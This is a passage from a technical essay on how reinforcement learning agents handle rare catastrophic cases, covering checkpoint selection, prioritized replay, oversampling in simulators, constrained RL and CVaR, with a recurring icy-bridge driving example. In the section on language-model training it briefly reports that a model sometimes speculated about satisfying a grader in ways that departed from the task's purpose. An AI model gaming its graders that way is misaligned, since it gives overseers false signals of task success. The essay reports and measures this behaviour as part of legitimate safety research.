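Here $g(x)$ is the difficulty of the start and $h(\theta)$ is the fragility of agent $\theta$. If an earlier agent fails 1,000 times as often as the final one, the predictor learns $g$ about 1,000 times as fast from the earlier agent's data. Its estimate of $h$ for the final agent may be badly wrong, but this is harmless because the error multiplies every start's score by the same number and leaves their proportions unchanged.

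If the assumption is false, guided testing can be worse than random testing. Suppose the earlier driving agents crashed mainly on sharp bends, which occur in 1 trip in 100. The predictor assigns a risk of 1% to bends and one in a million to everything else, including icy bridges. The test would include an icy bridge in 1 trip in 200,000, half its natural frequency. A crash there would count double to correct for this, so the estimate would still be right on average. But most tests would contain no such crash and would underestimate the failure rate. If the predictor assigned the bridge a risk of exactly zero, the test would never include it, and the estimate would be too low even on average.

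Forgetting can cause this. If the agent could once cross the bridge safely but later lost the skill, its training logs contain safe crossings, and the predictor may learn to rate bridges as harmless.

The method also helps little when every version of the agent fails equally often. An agent that never learns to cross the icy bridge crashes on it as often at the start of training as at the end. The earlier versions then provide no extra failures, and a log of 300,000 trips contains only about three icy bridges.

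Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that their approach is insufficient if the final agent's failures look nothing like the earlier ones. As a safeguard, they suggest running random tests alongside the guided ones and using the random estimate if those tests find several failures. This at most doubles the amount of testing. In their two tasks, the estimates were accurate, which suggests that the predictor had not overlooked any large group of failures. If it had, a few heavily weighted failures would have made the estimates erratic.

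### Choosing among 50 checkpoints

Uesato and colleagues then used failure estimates to try to identify the most reliable of 50 checkpoints of a humanoid agent. The checkpoints were spaced evenly through training, after an early period when the agent fell often.

In 500,000 random test episodes, more than the agent had needed for its training, 36 of the 50 checkpoints never fell. Random testing therefore could not rank those 36, and the choice among them was random. Divided evenly, the tests gave each checkpoint 10,000 episodes, and an agent that falls once in 110,000 episodes has a 91% chance of completing that many without a fall. Testing guided by the predictor quickly identified the weak checkpoints, and the checkpoint it selected was more than three times as reliable.

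To check these choices, Uesato and colleagues ran each checkpoint for 160,000 random episodes, 8 million in total, which took 231 days of processor time. Two checkpoints never fell. Reliability did not rise steadily over training, and the final checkpoint was not particularly robust. They conclude that training had included too few falls to reduce their frequency effectively.

As with forgetting, an agent's competence in a case it rarely meets can drift as training continues, so how well the last checkpoint handles that case depends on when training happened to stop.

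Choosing the checkpoint with the highest measured return can still select a dangerous one. Suppose 50 checkpoints of the driving agent are equally good on ordinary trips, but 25 of them always crash on icy bridges and the rest never do. If the developers test each on 10,000 trips, only two or three of the dangerous checkpoints will reach an icy bridge and crash. The test can't distinguish the other dangerous checkpoints from the safe ones, so a dangerous checkpoint will have the highest score nearly half the time, at either stake. At the smaller stake, even exact averages could favour a dangerous checkpoint if it earned 0.2 more per ordinary trip, because that gain would outweigh all its crashes.

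The highest-return checkpoint can be hard to find too. *Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning* (Echevarrieta, Arza and colleagues, 2026) found many reversals in average return during training, although Uesato and colleagues remark that it usually rises roughly steadily in deep reinforcement learning. Echevarrieta's team ran PPO, a widely used on-policy algorithm, 30 times on each of seven simulated control tasks. They scored each policy's drop from the best so far, from 0 for no drop to 1 for a drop to the run's average or below. The median score was 0.02 on a lunar landing task but 0.44 on a walking task. Testing policies periodically during training and keeping the best one gave a better policy than the alternatives in about two-thirds of comparisons.

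That advice applies only to average return. Echevarrieta and colleagues' preferred method tested each policy on five episodes, and a test of five trips would include an icy bridge once in 20,000 tests. They measured each policy's "true" return over 500 episodes, and even a test of that length would include an icy bridge only about once in 200 tests.

Some rules for selecting checkpoints give more weight to bad outcomes. *For SALE* (2023) compares checkpoints by their lowest return over a small number of episodes. One crash is enough to disqualify a checkpoint, but only if it occurs in those episodes. *Uncertainty-Guided Checkpoint Selection for Reinforcement Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) ranks checkpoints by their rewards on the training examples about which the model is most uncertain. This matched or beat selection with a separate validation set. It would probably not help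 with an agent that reliably makes the same mistake, such as braking hard on ice, because the agent isn't uncertain in those cases.

Averaging can mislead even within an episode. *RACE* (2026) describes a common method of ranking robot policies without running them, by measuring how closely, on average, their actions match recorded demonstrations. A policy that copies nearly every action but drops the object out of reach can score better than one that deviates slightly throughout but completes the task.

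### Evidence from language-model training

Studies of language models have found the same gap between the main score and other behaviour, mostly for behaviour far more common than one case in 100,000.

Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, trained small models on an arithmetic puzzle, rewarded them only for solving it, and measured how often they admitted it when they failed. Across 20 runs of the same procedure, the models solved between 34% and 49% of the puzzles but admitted between 26% and 90% of their failures. They then restored one run to its exact state at step 150 of 300 and continued it ten times, changing only the random sampling of answers. By the end, the ten continuations admitted between 11% and 88% of their failures. This was the widest spread in eight such tests, but it shows how much can change in the second half of training while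 the main score stays much steadier.

Admitting failure varied in these runs because the reward gave it no direct weight, even though it wasn't rare. A control experiment supports this. When nothing in the prompt determined whether a model should begin with a certain polite phrase, the phrase's frequency ranged from 0% to 90% across runs. When the prompt contained an explicit marker for it, 19 of 20 runs still followed the rule perfectly at the end. The reward gives the icy bridge at the smaller stake some weight, but so little that a similar drift is plausible.

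A good result from one training run may not carry over to the next. Choi, Kang and Ahn (2026), in *One Checkpoint, Many Runs*, surveyed the published descriptions of 300 fine-tuned language models. Only three gave results from more than one training run, and none reported how often a run fails. In 2,124 runs of their own, judging a training recipe by its mean or median score often meant approving one whose failure rate exceeded the stated tolerance.

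In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) tracked coding scores and harmful answers during supervised fine-tuning on insecure code, which can make a model give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Only 2 of 12 open models did so consistently. In the seven runs where the problem appeared, the model had learned an average of 93% of the coding task by the last checkpoint before it appeared. In one run, harmful answers began to increase after step 8 of 40, when the coding score was already close to its maximum. The final checkpoint was therefore one of the worst to keep. However, each test used only 720 responses, too few to rule out rare failures in the checkpoints that seemed safe. A harmful answer with a frequency of 1 in 1,000 would have about an even chance of not appearing in that many responses.

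A rising average can also hide a decline in one group of cases. *RePolicy* (2026) describes a model that checks whether AI agents are acting safely. Reinforcement learning raised the model's overall score from 86.95 to 88.15 and improved its results on five of six benchmarks, but its score on the sixth fell from 72.20 to 62.79. *Where RL Breaks* (2026) reports that a small model late in training solved mathematics problems in 24% of the attempts that contained certain phrases, such as "Let's recheck", and in 44% of the others. Attempts with these phrases made up 7% of the total, so if all of them had failed, the model's overall average would have fallen by less than two percentage points.

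Developers have begun to look for rarer behaviour during training. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude 4 was the first model family for which Anthropic ran an alignment assessment during training. Anthropic's *System Card* for a later model, Claude Opus 4.8 (2026), describes an automated review of several hundred thousand transcripts from across much of the training process. In about 0.1% of episodes, the model speculated about how to satisfy a grader in ways that departed from the task's purpose. A sample that large would contain hundreds of such episodes, but only a few examples of a behaviour that occurred once in 100,000 episodes. The card's formal evaluations used the final version of the model unless otherwise stated. None of these studies traces a failure as rare as the icy bridge from one checkpoint to the next.

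### Better learning curves

One possible remedy is to plot the two parts of the decomposition, $J_{\text{ordinary}}$ and $J_{\text{rare}}$, separately. Safety benchmarks often plot a separate curve for unsafe behaviour, but that curve is usually an average too. To measure $J_{\text{rare}}$, developers need the same deliberate tests on icy bridges that distinguish forgetting from late learning.

The table adds average returns to the earlier example of an agent that learns to cross the icy bridge and then forgets how. For each checkpoint, the developers run 10,000 random trips and 1,000 trips that start on an icy bridge. None of the random trips happens to include an icy bridge.

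| | After 100 updates | After 1,000 | After 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average return on random trips | 92.0 | 99.8 | 100.0 |
| Crash rate on icy bridges | 60% | 2% | 99% |
| Icy bridges met in training so far, on average | 1 | 10 | 50 |
| True average return, smaller stake | 91.9 | 99.8 | 99.9 |
| True average return, larger stake | −508 | 79.8 | −890 |

The last checkpoint looks best on random trips. It also has the highest true average at the smaller stake, although it crashes on almost every icy bridge. At the larger stake, the middle checkpoint is by far the best. The separately measured crash rate is accurate to within about three percentage points, and measuring it takes a tenth as many trips as the test that did not reveal the problem.

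*MiRL* (2026) uses a similar method for language models that work through a computer's command line. For each type of mistake, the researchers restarted the model from points in recorded tasks where it had been about to make that mistake, sampled 16 continuations from each point, and counted how often the model repeated it. Training that rewarded only the final outcome did not consistently reduce these rates. Training aimed at specific mistakes reduced several of them, but the rate of printing a binary file as text, which was already low, stayed at about 5%.

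Failure rates are easier to read on a logarithmic scale. On an ordinary scale that runs from 0 to 10%, rates of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000 both look like zero, although the first is 100 times as high. A logarithmic scale gives each tenfold change the same height. But it can't show a rate of zero, which is the result of most tests for rare failures.

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, face this problem when they estimate how often OpenAI's models misbehave. They take past conversations, have a new model write the next response, and compare the predicted rates with those seen after release. If a test of $N$ responses contains $K$ failures, they use

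$$\frac{K+\tfrac12}{N+1}$$

as the estimate. This makes it possible to compare rates as ratios even when there are no failures. But with zero failures, the number depends only on the size of the test. For 10,000 trips without a crash, it gives 1 in 20,000, five times the driving agent's true crash rate. A learning curve should therefore show an interval around each point, and for a test without failures, it should mark the highest rate that the test leaves plausible.

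An interval around an estimated failure rate accounts only for random sampling error. Williams and colleagues predicted that one model would misuse its browser as a calculator in 1.7 of every 100,000 conversations, but the actual rate was 35.2. They attribute the error mainly to differences between their simulation and real use. They also note that a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a million simulated ones (the chance is about 10%).

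When many situations are known, developers can plot the worst result among them. This would have exposed the drop on *RePolicy*'s sixth benchmark. Every situation needs enough episodes, because the lowest score among 100 situations with only a few episodes each may reflect bad luck more than a lack of skill. The plot also covers only situations that someone has thought to list. A guided search can help extend the list, as long as earlier agents failed in those situations too.

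Each of these curves should also show how many times the agent has met each case in training and in testing. Otherwise, a score of 100 looks the same whether the agent met no icy bridges or 1,000. Developers could also plot the crash rate against the number of icy bridges met in training instead of the number of updates, which would help show whether the agent has had too few examples or has failed to learn from them.

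## Replaying and oversampling rare cases

An agent that has crossed too few icy bridges needs more training on them. Developers can train it more often on the crossings it has already recorded, or use a simulator to make icy bridges more common. Either way, they must decide whether to correct for the changed frequency, because without a correction the agent no longer maximises its original average return.

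### Replaying surprising experiences

DQN's replay buffer held the last million steps and drew from them uniformly at random, so a crash was no more likely to come up than any other step. Schaul, Quan and colleagues (2015), in *Prioritized Experience Replay*, made the agent train more often on steps that it had predicted badly. In its simplest form, the prediction error for a step from state $s$ to state $s'$ is

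$$\delta=r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)$$

This is the difference between the return the agent expected from action $a$ and the return it expects after seeing the reward $r$ and the next state. The algorithm repeats four steps:

1. Store each new experience with the highest priority so far, so that the agent is likely to train on it soon.
2. Draw a batch, picking experience $i$ with probability $P(i)=p_i^{\alpha}/\sum_k p_k^{\alpha}$, where $p_i$ is its priority.
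3. Recalculate the error of each experience in the batch and set its priority to $|\delta_i|$ plus a small constant, which keeps every experience in play.
4. Update the network in proportion to $w_i\delta_i$, where $w_i=\big(1/(N\,P(i))\big)^{\beta}$ and $N$ is the number of stored experiences.

The exponent $\alpha$ controls how strongly the errors affect the draw. When $\alpha$ is 0 the draw is uniform, and when it is 1 the draw is proportional to the priorities. The exponent $\beta$ controls how much the weights correct for the uneven draw. A second version of the algorithm ranks the experiences by error and sets each priority to one divided by the rank.

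Suppose a buffer holds 100,000 trips, each stored as one experience, and one of them ended in a crash on the icy bridge. The agent's predictions are typically off by 10 on ordinary trips and by the whole penalty on the crash. With the exponents that worked best on Atari games, the chance that a single draw picks the crash is:

| | Smaller stake | Larger stake |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform replay | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
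| Priority by size of error, $\alpha=0.6$ | about 1 in 1,600 | about 1 in 7 |
| Priority by rank, $\alpha=0.7$ | about 1 in 100 | about 1 in 100 |

Ranking ignores how much is at stake, since the largest error has rank 1 whatever its size. Clipping can have a similar effect on the first version. If developers capped errors at 10, a crash would get no more priority than a typical trip. Schaul and colleagues clipped rewards and errors to between −1 and 1, and they suspect this is why their two versions performed about equally well.

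In their first test, the *Blind Cliffwalk*, an agent passes through $n$ states in a row and chooses between two actions in each. The wrong action ends the episode, and the agent earns a reward only if it chooses correctly in all $n$ states, so random choices succeed on average once in $2^n$ attempts. The researchers filled the buffer with every possible sequence. For $n=16$, this gave 131,070 steps, only one of which carried a reward.

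Under uniform replay, most updates use failures that teach the agent nothing new. Prioritized replay soon selects the rewarded step. Once the agent has learned that step's value, the step before it has a large prediction error and gets replayed in turn, so the value estimates spread back to the start. Uniform replay was the slowest method tested, and the number of updates needed differed by several orders of magnitude between methods.

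On 49 Atari games, prioritized replay raised DQN's median score from 48% to 106%, where 0% is random play and 100% is a human player. It improved the score in 41 of the games. With Double DQN, a more accurate successor, prioritized replay raised the median over 57 games from 111% to 128%, and learning was about twice as fast. These results show that prioritized replay makes learning more efficient in general, but they do not measure how agents handle rare disasters.

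### What full correction gives back

With $\beta=1$, the weights cancel the uneven draw exactly. If experience $i$ would change the network by $g_i$, the average change per draw is

$$\sum_i P(i)\,\frac{1}{N\,P(i)}\,g_i=\frac1N\sum_i g_i$$

which is the same as under uniform replay. The agent again maximises the average over whatever the buffer contains, and only the noise has changed. With priority by rank, the crash comes up about once in 100 draws, with about a thousandth of its full weight. At the smaller stake, the agent gets a push of about 10 every 100 draws instead of one push of 10,000 every 100,000 draws. Both average 0.1 per draw.

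Smaller updates suit a neural network better because a gradient is reliable only for small changes to the weights. Schaul and colleagues point out that frequent small updates let the network recalculate the gradient along the way. A limit on update size also removes less of the stake when each update is small. But full correction leaves each case's share of the expected loss unchanged, so at the smaller stake the agent still gains more by learning to merge first.

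In their Double DQN experiments, they corrected the bias only partly at first and raised $\beta$ to 1 by the end of training, reasoning that bias matters most when the policy is close to its final form. They also tried full correction throughout training on a few games. The agent learned more slowly at first than it did with no correction, but it was less likely to settle early on a poor policy.

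Leaving out the correction can be useful when the original average is the wrong goal. In a supervised experiment on handwritten digits, researchers removed 99% of the training images of the digits 0 to 4 but tested on all ten digits equally. A network trained with uncorrected prioritized sampling did better than one trained with uniform sampling, and nearly as well as one trained with errors on the scarce digits deliberately multiplied by 100.

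### What replay cannot supply

Replay cannot help with an event the agent has never experienced. In the Blind Cliffwalk, the researchers put the successful sequence into the buffer themselves. With $n=16$, an agent acting at random would need 65,536 attempts on average to find it.

The buffer can also discard the record of an old crash even if it has a high priority. Schaul and colleagues suggest using priorities to decide what to erase too, while the intrinsic fear method keeps its examples of danger in a permanent buffer.

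Even a crash that stays in the buffer can lose its priority. Once the agent predicts the crash correctly, the error is small and the algorithm rarely draws it. If training on ordinary trips later worsens that prediction, the stored priority remains low, because the algorithm recalculates an error only when it draws the experience. One remedy the researchers propose is a priority bonus that grows with the time since the last draw.

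A large prediction error may also come from noise. Suppose one road always earns 100 points and another earns 0 or 200 with equal probability. An agent that correctly expects an average of 100 from both will still be off by 100 on every trip along the second road. Prioritized replay will keep replaying those trips although the agent has nothing left to learn from them.

Carrasco-Davis, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay*, address this by separating uncertainty that more data can remove from randomness that will always remain. They train ten predictors, each of which estimates the whole distribution of returns. The removable uncertainty $E$ combines the predictors' disagreement with the squared distance between their average prediction and the observed target. The spread of their averaged distribution estimates the remaining randomness, $A$. The priority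 is

$$p_i=\frac12\log\left(1+\frac{E}{A}\right)$$

This formula comes from a simple statistical model, where it gives the reduction in uncertainty, measured as entropy, from one noisy observation of a normally distributed quantity. $E$ is the variance of the quantity before the observation, and $A$ is the variance of the noise.

One test used five gambles with the same average payoff but standard deviations from 0.1 to 2.1. Ordinary prioritized replay kept choosing the noisiest gamble. The new priority produced more accurate estimates, almost as good as those of a method that was given the true errors. On 57 Atari games, it had a higher median score than ordinary prioritized replay. It also beat a matching set of ten predictors that used prediction errors as priorities, so the extra predictors alone do not explain the gain. Each result averages only three runs, and the new priority did worse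 on a few games, such as *Breakout*.

When a catastrophe is partly a matter of luck, the new priority does not reflect the size of the penalty, a drawback it shares with ranking. For example, if even careful drivers sometimes crash on an icy bridge, making the penalty ten times larger multiplies both $E$ and $A$ by 100, so the priority stays the same.

### Making the danger common in a simulator

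A simulator can produce events that the agent has never encountered. The algorithm by Frank and colleagues uses a simulator to estimate the value of a fixed policy when a rare event occurs with probability $\varepsilon$, whatever the agent does. The simulator raises this probability to $\hat\varepsilon$ and changes nothing else, so the algorithm can correct its estimates without knowing how the rest of the environment works. It weights each step with the rare event by $\varepsilon/\hat\varepsilon$ and each normal step by $(1-\varepsilon)/(1-\hat\varepsilon)$.

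The algorithm chooses the rate from the rare event's share of the policy's value:

$$\hat\varepsilon=\frac{|T|}{|T|+|U|}$$

Here $T$ is the event's contribution, its true probability multiplied by the return that follows it, and $U$ is the contribution of normal steps. Neither number is available in advance, so the algorithm starts with a rate of one half, keeps running averages of both contributions, and adjusts the rate after every step. Lower and upper limits on the rate ensure that the algorithm never stops sampling either kind of step.

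For an agent that always crashes on the icy bridge, $T$ is about 0.1 at the smaller stake and 1,000 at the larger stake, while $U$ is about 100. The algorithm would include an icy bridge in about 1 trip in 1,000 at the smaller stake and in 10 trips out of 11 at the larger stake.

In randomly generated environments, the algorithm was almost as accurate as one that was given every transition probability and could change all of them. In the telecommunications task, its estimate of the network's value converged quickly, while the estimate from ordinary temporal-difference learning fluctuated and converged slowly. Fast convergence mattered because each episode simulated ten years of traffic.

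An agent trained with the same rule could learn to cross the bridge safely and then forget how. Once it had learned, a bridge trip would return 100 like any other, $T$ would shrink to 0.001, and the rate would fall back to 1 in 100,000 unless the lower limit stopped it. At that rate, the agent would get almost no further practice.

Ciosek and Whiteson's algorithm, OFFER, trains the policy and adjusts the simulator together. Nobody has to tell it which events are dangerous. It needs a simulator with adjustable *environment variables*, such as wind speed or friction, and it draws their values from a distribution with parameters $\psi$. After each simulated episode, it makes two updates. The first is a policy gradient step with the weight

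$$w=\frac{p(s_1)}{f_\psi(s_1)}\prod_t\frac{p(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)}{f_\psi(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)}$$

where $p$ gives the real probabilities and $f_\psi$ the simulated ones. The second changes $\psi$ to reduce the variance of the policy gradient, which makes conditions with a large effect on the gradient more common. Ciosek and Whiteson report that the combined process converges to a locally optimal policy. But OFFER learns only from conditions it has drawn, so it can still overlook a danger that its initial distribution almost never produces.

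The icy bridge shows how much such an adjustment can achieve. Suppose again that each bridge trip adds $L$ to the gradient estimate and ordinary trips add noise with standard deviation $\sigma=10$. The variance is lowest when the bridge appears in a fraction $pL/(pL+\sigma)$ of trips, which is about 1% at the smaller stake and 99% at the larger. The number of trips needed for the signal to equal the noise is then

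$$N\approx\frac{\sigma^2}{(pL)^2}+\frac{2\sigma}{pL}$$

Oversampling reduces the number of trips needed from 100,000 to one at the larger stake, and from 110,000 to about 10,200 at the smaller stake. The agent no longer has to wait to encounter the bridge, but it still has to average out the noise from ordinary trips.

*Dense reinforcement learning* also addresses that noise. *Dense Reinforcement Learning for Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) used it to train simulated traffic that exposes the weaknesses of a self-driving car. The method removes the moments when nothing critical happens from the training data and joins the remaining ones together. Liu and Feng's theorem about setting ordinary contributions to zero describes the benefit. In tests with a real car on highway and urban test tracks, surrounded by simulated traffic, the method made safety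 evaluation between 1,000 and 100,000 times faster. However, it trains the traffic, so it makes the tests harder without improving the car's driving.

### Restarting where the agent falls short

If a simulator can save and restore its state, developers can also start episodes close to the danger. Starting half of all trips on the icy bridge would cut the distribution mismatch coefficient for bridge trips from 100,000 to 2, so a small gradient would be much better evidence of competence on the bridge.

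Gros, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Through Regret and State Restorations in Evaluation Stages*, automate the choice of starting points in a method called RARE. During training, it saves states that the agent has rarely seen or whose estimated values don't fit the steps that follow. Every 10,000 episodes, it reduces this archive to a fixed number of states, between 127 and 292 in the racing tests, and runs the current policy from each one to see how well it does. It then estimates the *regret*:

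$$\hat R(s)=E_{\text{best}}(s)-E_\pi(s)$$

Here $E_\pi(s)$ is the policy's current score from state $s$, such as its chance of reaching the goal, and $E_{\text{best}}(s)$ is the best score measured so far from similar states. One version of RARE starts more episodes in states with high regret. The other trains more often on stored episodes that began in such states.

In the racing tests, the agent must steer a car to a finish line without hitting a wall. On one map, DQN finished with probability 0.5, RARE with 0.74, and Go-Explore, which restarts from rarely visited states, with 0.65. RARE did no better than DQN on the simplest map. In a grid world with moving obstacles, DQN never found the goal, with or without prioritized replay, while both versions of RARE did. The averages leave out training runs that never reached the goal, so they overstate the methods' reliability.

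Regret matters because some failures are unavoidable. Gros and colleagues built a map where even the best driver often fails in one narrow passage. When they chose starting points by failure rate alone, the agent spent too much of its training there. When they used regret instead, the agent practised the passage only until it had little left to gain there, and it did better overall.

RARE can only return to states the agent has already reached, whereas the two methods that change the simulator can create new ones. The methods also differ in what developers must provide:

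| Method | What it must know | What it must control |
|---|---|---|
| Prioritized replay, Schaul and colleagues | The agent's own prediction errors | Which stored experiences to train on |
| Adaptive event rate, Frank and colleagues | Which event is rare, and its true probability | The event's rate in a simulator |
| OFFER, Ciosek and Whiteson | The real and simulated probabilities of each episode's conditions | Environment variables such as wind |
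| RARE, Gros and colleagues | How to score the policy from a given state | Where episodes start |

### The price of oversampling

Oversampling a case by a factor of $k$ without correcting for it changes the average return roughly as multiplying its penalty by $k$ would. It also gives the agent the missing examples, which a larger penalty doesn't, but it can distort the agent's decisions. At the smaller stake, driving slower all winter loses 0.2 points per trip and saves only 0.1. If icy bridges are more than twice as common in training as on real roads, the same precaution appears worthwhile.

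Stronger oversampling can make the agent too cautious. Suppose half of all simulated trips cross an icy bridge that the agent has not yet learned to cross, and the agent can stay in the garage for a return of 0. Driving returns −4,900 on average in the simulator, so the agent learns to stay in the garage, even though the same driving would average 99.9 on real roads. Importance sampling would remove this distortion. Oversampling would also do no harm if the agent could see the ice, could change its behavior there without changing it elsewhere, and already knew that gentle braking works, because gentle braking is right on ice however common ice is.

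Developers sometimes want an agent to be more cautious than maximising average return would make it. Szlak and Shamir (2021), in *Replay For Safety*, achieve this by deliberately biasing replay. Their agent stores its experiences and replays the actions whose rewards vary most, strongly favouring the worst outcomes. They prove that the learned values converge if the replay probabilities do, but these values reflect an environment where bad outcomes are more common than in the real one.

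In their first grid world, a risky move earns 100 points with probability 0.6 and loses 100 with probability 0.4, so its average gain is 20. If half the updates for this move replay its worst outcome, the agent learns an average of $0.5\times20+0.5\times(-100)=-40$. Safe moves lose only 1 point, so the agent takes a longer route around the risky cells. In a second grid world, where moves sometimes don't go where intended, it walks further from the edge of a cliff. In both, the agent gives up a little expected return for safety.

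Too much pessimism can also be dangerous. Szlak and Shamir also tried an older method that gives bad surprises more weight than good ones. At every setting they tested in the cliff world, the agent either walked along the edge or jumped off at once. Jumping makes sense to an agent that expects to fall eventually, because it loses another point with each step it takes before falling.

Oversampling may also harm ordinary performance, since practice on icy bridges takes training away from merging. Huang and colleagues' ranking implies that a network with room for only one of the two skills would switch from merging to the smaller-stake bridge once the bridge was oversampled more than about fivefold. RARE guards against forgetting by reserving part of its training for the task's normal starting points, and it reserves more when the agent does badly from them.

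Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, found no such loss in simulated urban driving. Their agent had to keep an average risk cost below a limit, but this cost was close to zero at most steps, with occasional spikes. They therefore based replay priorities on the prediction errors for reward and risk, giving more weight to whichever was larger. They trained several versions of the agent on 1,300 recorded traffic scenarios. With the limit set to 1, all versions earned similar rewards, but only one kept its cost within the limit. That version combined prioritized replay with a network that remembers past observations.

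On 75 new scenarios, at the strictest limit, the full agent's average risk to other road users was 0.071, compared with 0.165 without prioritized replay. Risk here is the probability of a collision multiplied by the likely harm. Results varied widely between scenarios, and when the agent considered only its own risk, prioritized replay increased the risk to others at one of the three limits. The study shows that replaying rare spikes in risk can work without lowering the average reward. But 75 scenarios are too few to show whether the agent had lost another rarely needed skill, or how it would handle a danger as rare as the icy bridge.

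## Safe reinforcement learning: constraints and tail objectives

Li and Okhrin's driving agent had to maximise reward while keeping its average risk cost below a limit. With this approach, called *constrained reinforcement learning*, nobody has to decide in advance how many points a crash should lose. Other methods keep a single reward but maximise its average over the worst episodes instead of all episodes. Both approaches can give a catastrophe more weight, but only if the agent encounters it.

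### A limit on average cost

The constrained problem is

$$\max_{\pi}\;J_r(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_c(\pi)\le d$$

Here $J_r$ is the expected return, $J_c$ is the expected total of a separate cost over an episode, and $d$ is a limit that the developers choose. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Ray, Achiam and Amodei, proposes this constrained formulation as the standard way to give an agent safety requirements. The paper raises two objections to using a fixed penalty instead. First, developers can't check before training how safe the agent will be with a given penalty. If the penalty is too small, the agent behaves dangerously, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing. Second, a fixed penalty does nothing to keep the agent within its safety requirements during training.

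OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) explains the alternative with a car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. The developers choose an acceptable collision rate, and the algorithm raises the fine until the car meets it. In the usual *Lagrangian* method, the fine is a multiplier $\lambda$. The agent maximises $J_r-\lambda J_c$, and after each batch the algorithm sets

$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\;\lambda+\eta\,(\hat J_c-d)\big)$$

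where $\hat J_c$ is the average cost in the batch and $\eta$ is a step size. The fine goes up when the measured cost is above the limit and down when it is below.

A limit on expected cost limits an average, so a policy can satisfy it while failing a rare case every time. Suppose the developers of the driving agent remove the crash penalty from the reward and instead assign a cost of 1 to each crash. An agent that crashes on every icy bridge has an expected cost of 0.00001 per trip. If the limit is one crash in 10,000 trips, the agent meets it, so $\lambda$ falls to zero and crashing no longer counts against the agent. If taking bends too fast earned more reward, the agent could cause nine more crashes per 100,000 trips that way and still meet the limit.

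A stricter limit does change which policy is best. Driving slower all winter loses 0.2 points per trip, which was too much at the smaller stake. With a limit of one crash in a million trips, $\lambda$ has to rise to 20,000, where slowing down becomes worthwhile. The developers don't need to work out this value.

But the algorithm needs crashes to find the right fine. In 99% of batches of 1,000 trips, the measured cost is zero and the fine falls slightly. With a step size that raises the fine by about 1,000 per crash, the fine reaches 20,000 after about 22 crashes, or 2.2 million trips. A larger step size would be quicker, but the fine would swing widely after each crash.

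Ray and colleagues mention other kinds of constraint. A *chance constraint* limits the probability that an episode's total cost exceeds some level, and an agent that always crashes on the bridge satisfies it whenever the permitted probability is above 1 in 100,000. A constraint on every state separately is much stronger:

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[c(s,a)]\le d\quad\text{for every state } s$$

This formula does not include how often the agent encounters ice, so an agent that always brakes hard on ice violates the constraint even if it rarely encounters ice. To enforce the constraint, the developers still need data from the bridge or a reliable prediction of what would happen there.

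Critics object that constraints only move the problem from the reward to the cost function, which somebody has to write and can get wrong. The agent receives no penalty for a danger that nobody included. Ray and colleagues reply that developers can learn cost functions from human judgements, just as they learn rewards. They also expect a rule such as not hitting people to transfer between tasks better than a reward does. That would help with a rare case if the rule already covered it, as a general cost for crashes covers the icy bridge.

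### What safety benchmarks measure

Safety Gym is a set of simulated tasks for comparing constrained algorithms. A robot moves through a cluttered space to reach a goal, press buttons or push a box, and it incurs a cost when it runs into things. The simulator rearranges the space at the start of every episode, so the robot can't memorise a route. Ray and colleagues recommend reporting the final policy's return, whether it satisfies the constraint, and the average cost over all of training. In their tests, Lagrangian methods did better than CPO, which later forgot the rule about the coffee mug.

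Later benchmarks added more tasks and faster simulation. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested 16 algorithms in 54 environments, whose hazards include pillars, fragile vases, moving objects, forbidden areas and speed limits. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) moved the simulation onto graphics processors and trained seven safe algorithms on eight tasks, each at three difficulty levels.

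Plotting cost separately from return shows trade-offs that return alone can hide. In one CRAX episode, an ordinary agent drove straight through hazards and reached 33 goals, while a constrained agent went around most of the hazards and reached 31. Their returns would hardly distinguish them. Across the 24 combinations of task and difficulty, a Lagrangian method stayed within the cost limit in 96%, but it had the highest reward among the safe policies in only two combinations. Another method, P3O, stayed within the limit in 71% and had the highest reward among the safe policies in eight.

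These hazards are standing features of the tasks, and the agent can run into them in any episode, so they aren't rare in the way the icy bridge is. The cost curve is also an average. Tomilin and colleagues write their constraint so that it must hold from every starting state, which would include a start on an icy bridge, but they call a policy safe if its average cost over 128 test episodes is below 25. A 1-in-100,000 event would appear in about one of every 780 such tests. Even in an exact average over all possible episodes, a crash that rare with a cost of 10,000 would add only 0.1.

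Average cost over training is a sensible measure for a robot that learns in the real world, where every accident does harm. But it favours algorithms that have few accidents during training, and an agent learns to handle danger from those accidents. In a simulator, where crashes are harmless, a low training cost may mean the agent has had little practice in handling danger.

Faster simulators would make it practical to add rare hazards to benchmarks. CRAX simulates about a million steps per second on two of its tasks. At that speed, 100,000 episodes of 1,000 steps each would take less than two minutes, so a benchmark could include a hazard as rare as the icy bridge and still test how agents handle it.

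### Averaging over the worst episodes

*Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) is the average return over the worst chosen fraction $\alpha$ of episodes:

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(G)=\mathbb{E}\big[G\mid G\le q_\alpha\big]$$

Here $G$ is an episode's return, and a fraction $\alpha$ of episodes have returns at or below $q_\alpha$. Some papers use $1-\alpha$ as the level instead, so the worst 0.1% of episodes corresponds to the 0.999 level. With $\alpha=1$, CVaR is the expected return.

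Suppose the driving agent always crashes on icy bridges and its developers maximise CVaR over the worst 5% of trips. Every crash falls in that group, but crashes make up only $0.00001/0.05$ of it, or 1 in 5,000. The rest are ordinary trips that went somewhat badly, with an average return of about 79. The crashes lower the CVaR to about 77 at the smaller stake and to about −19,900 at the larger one.

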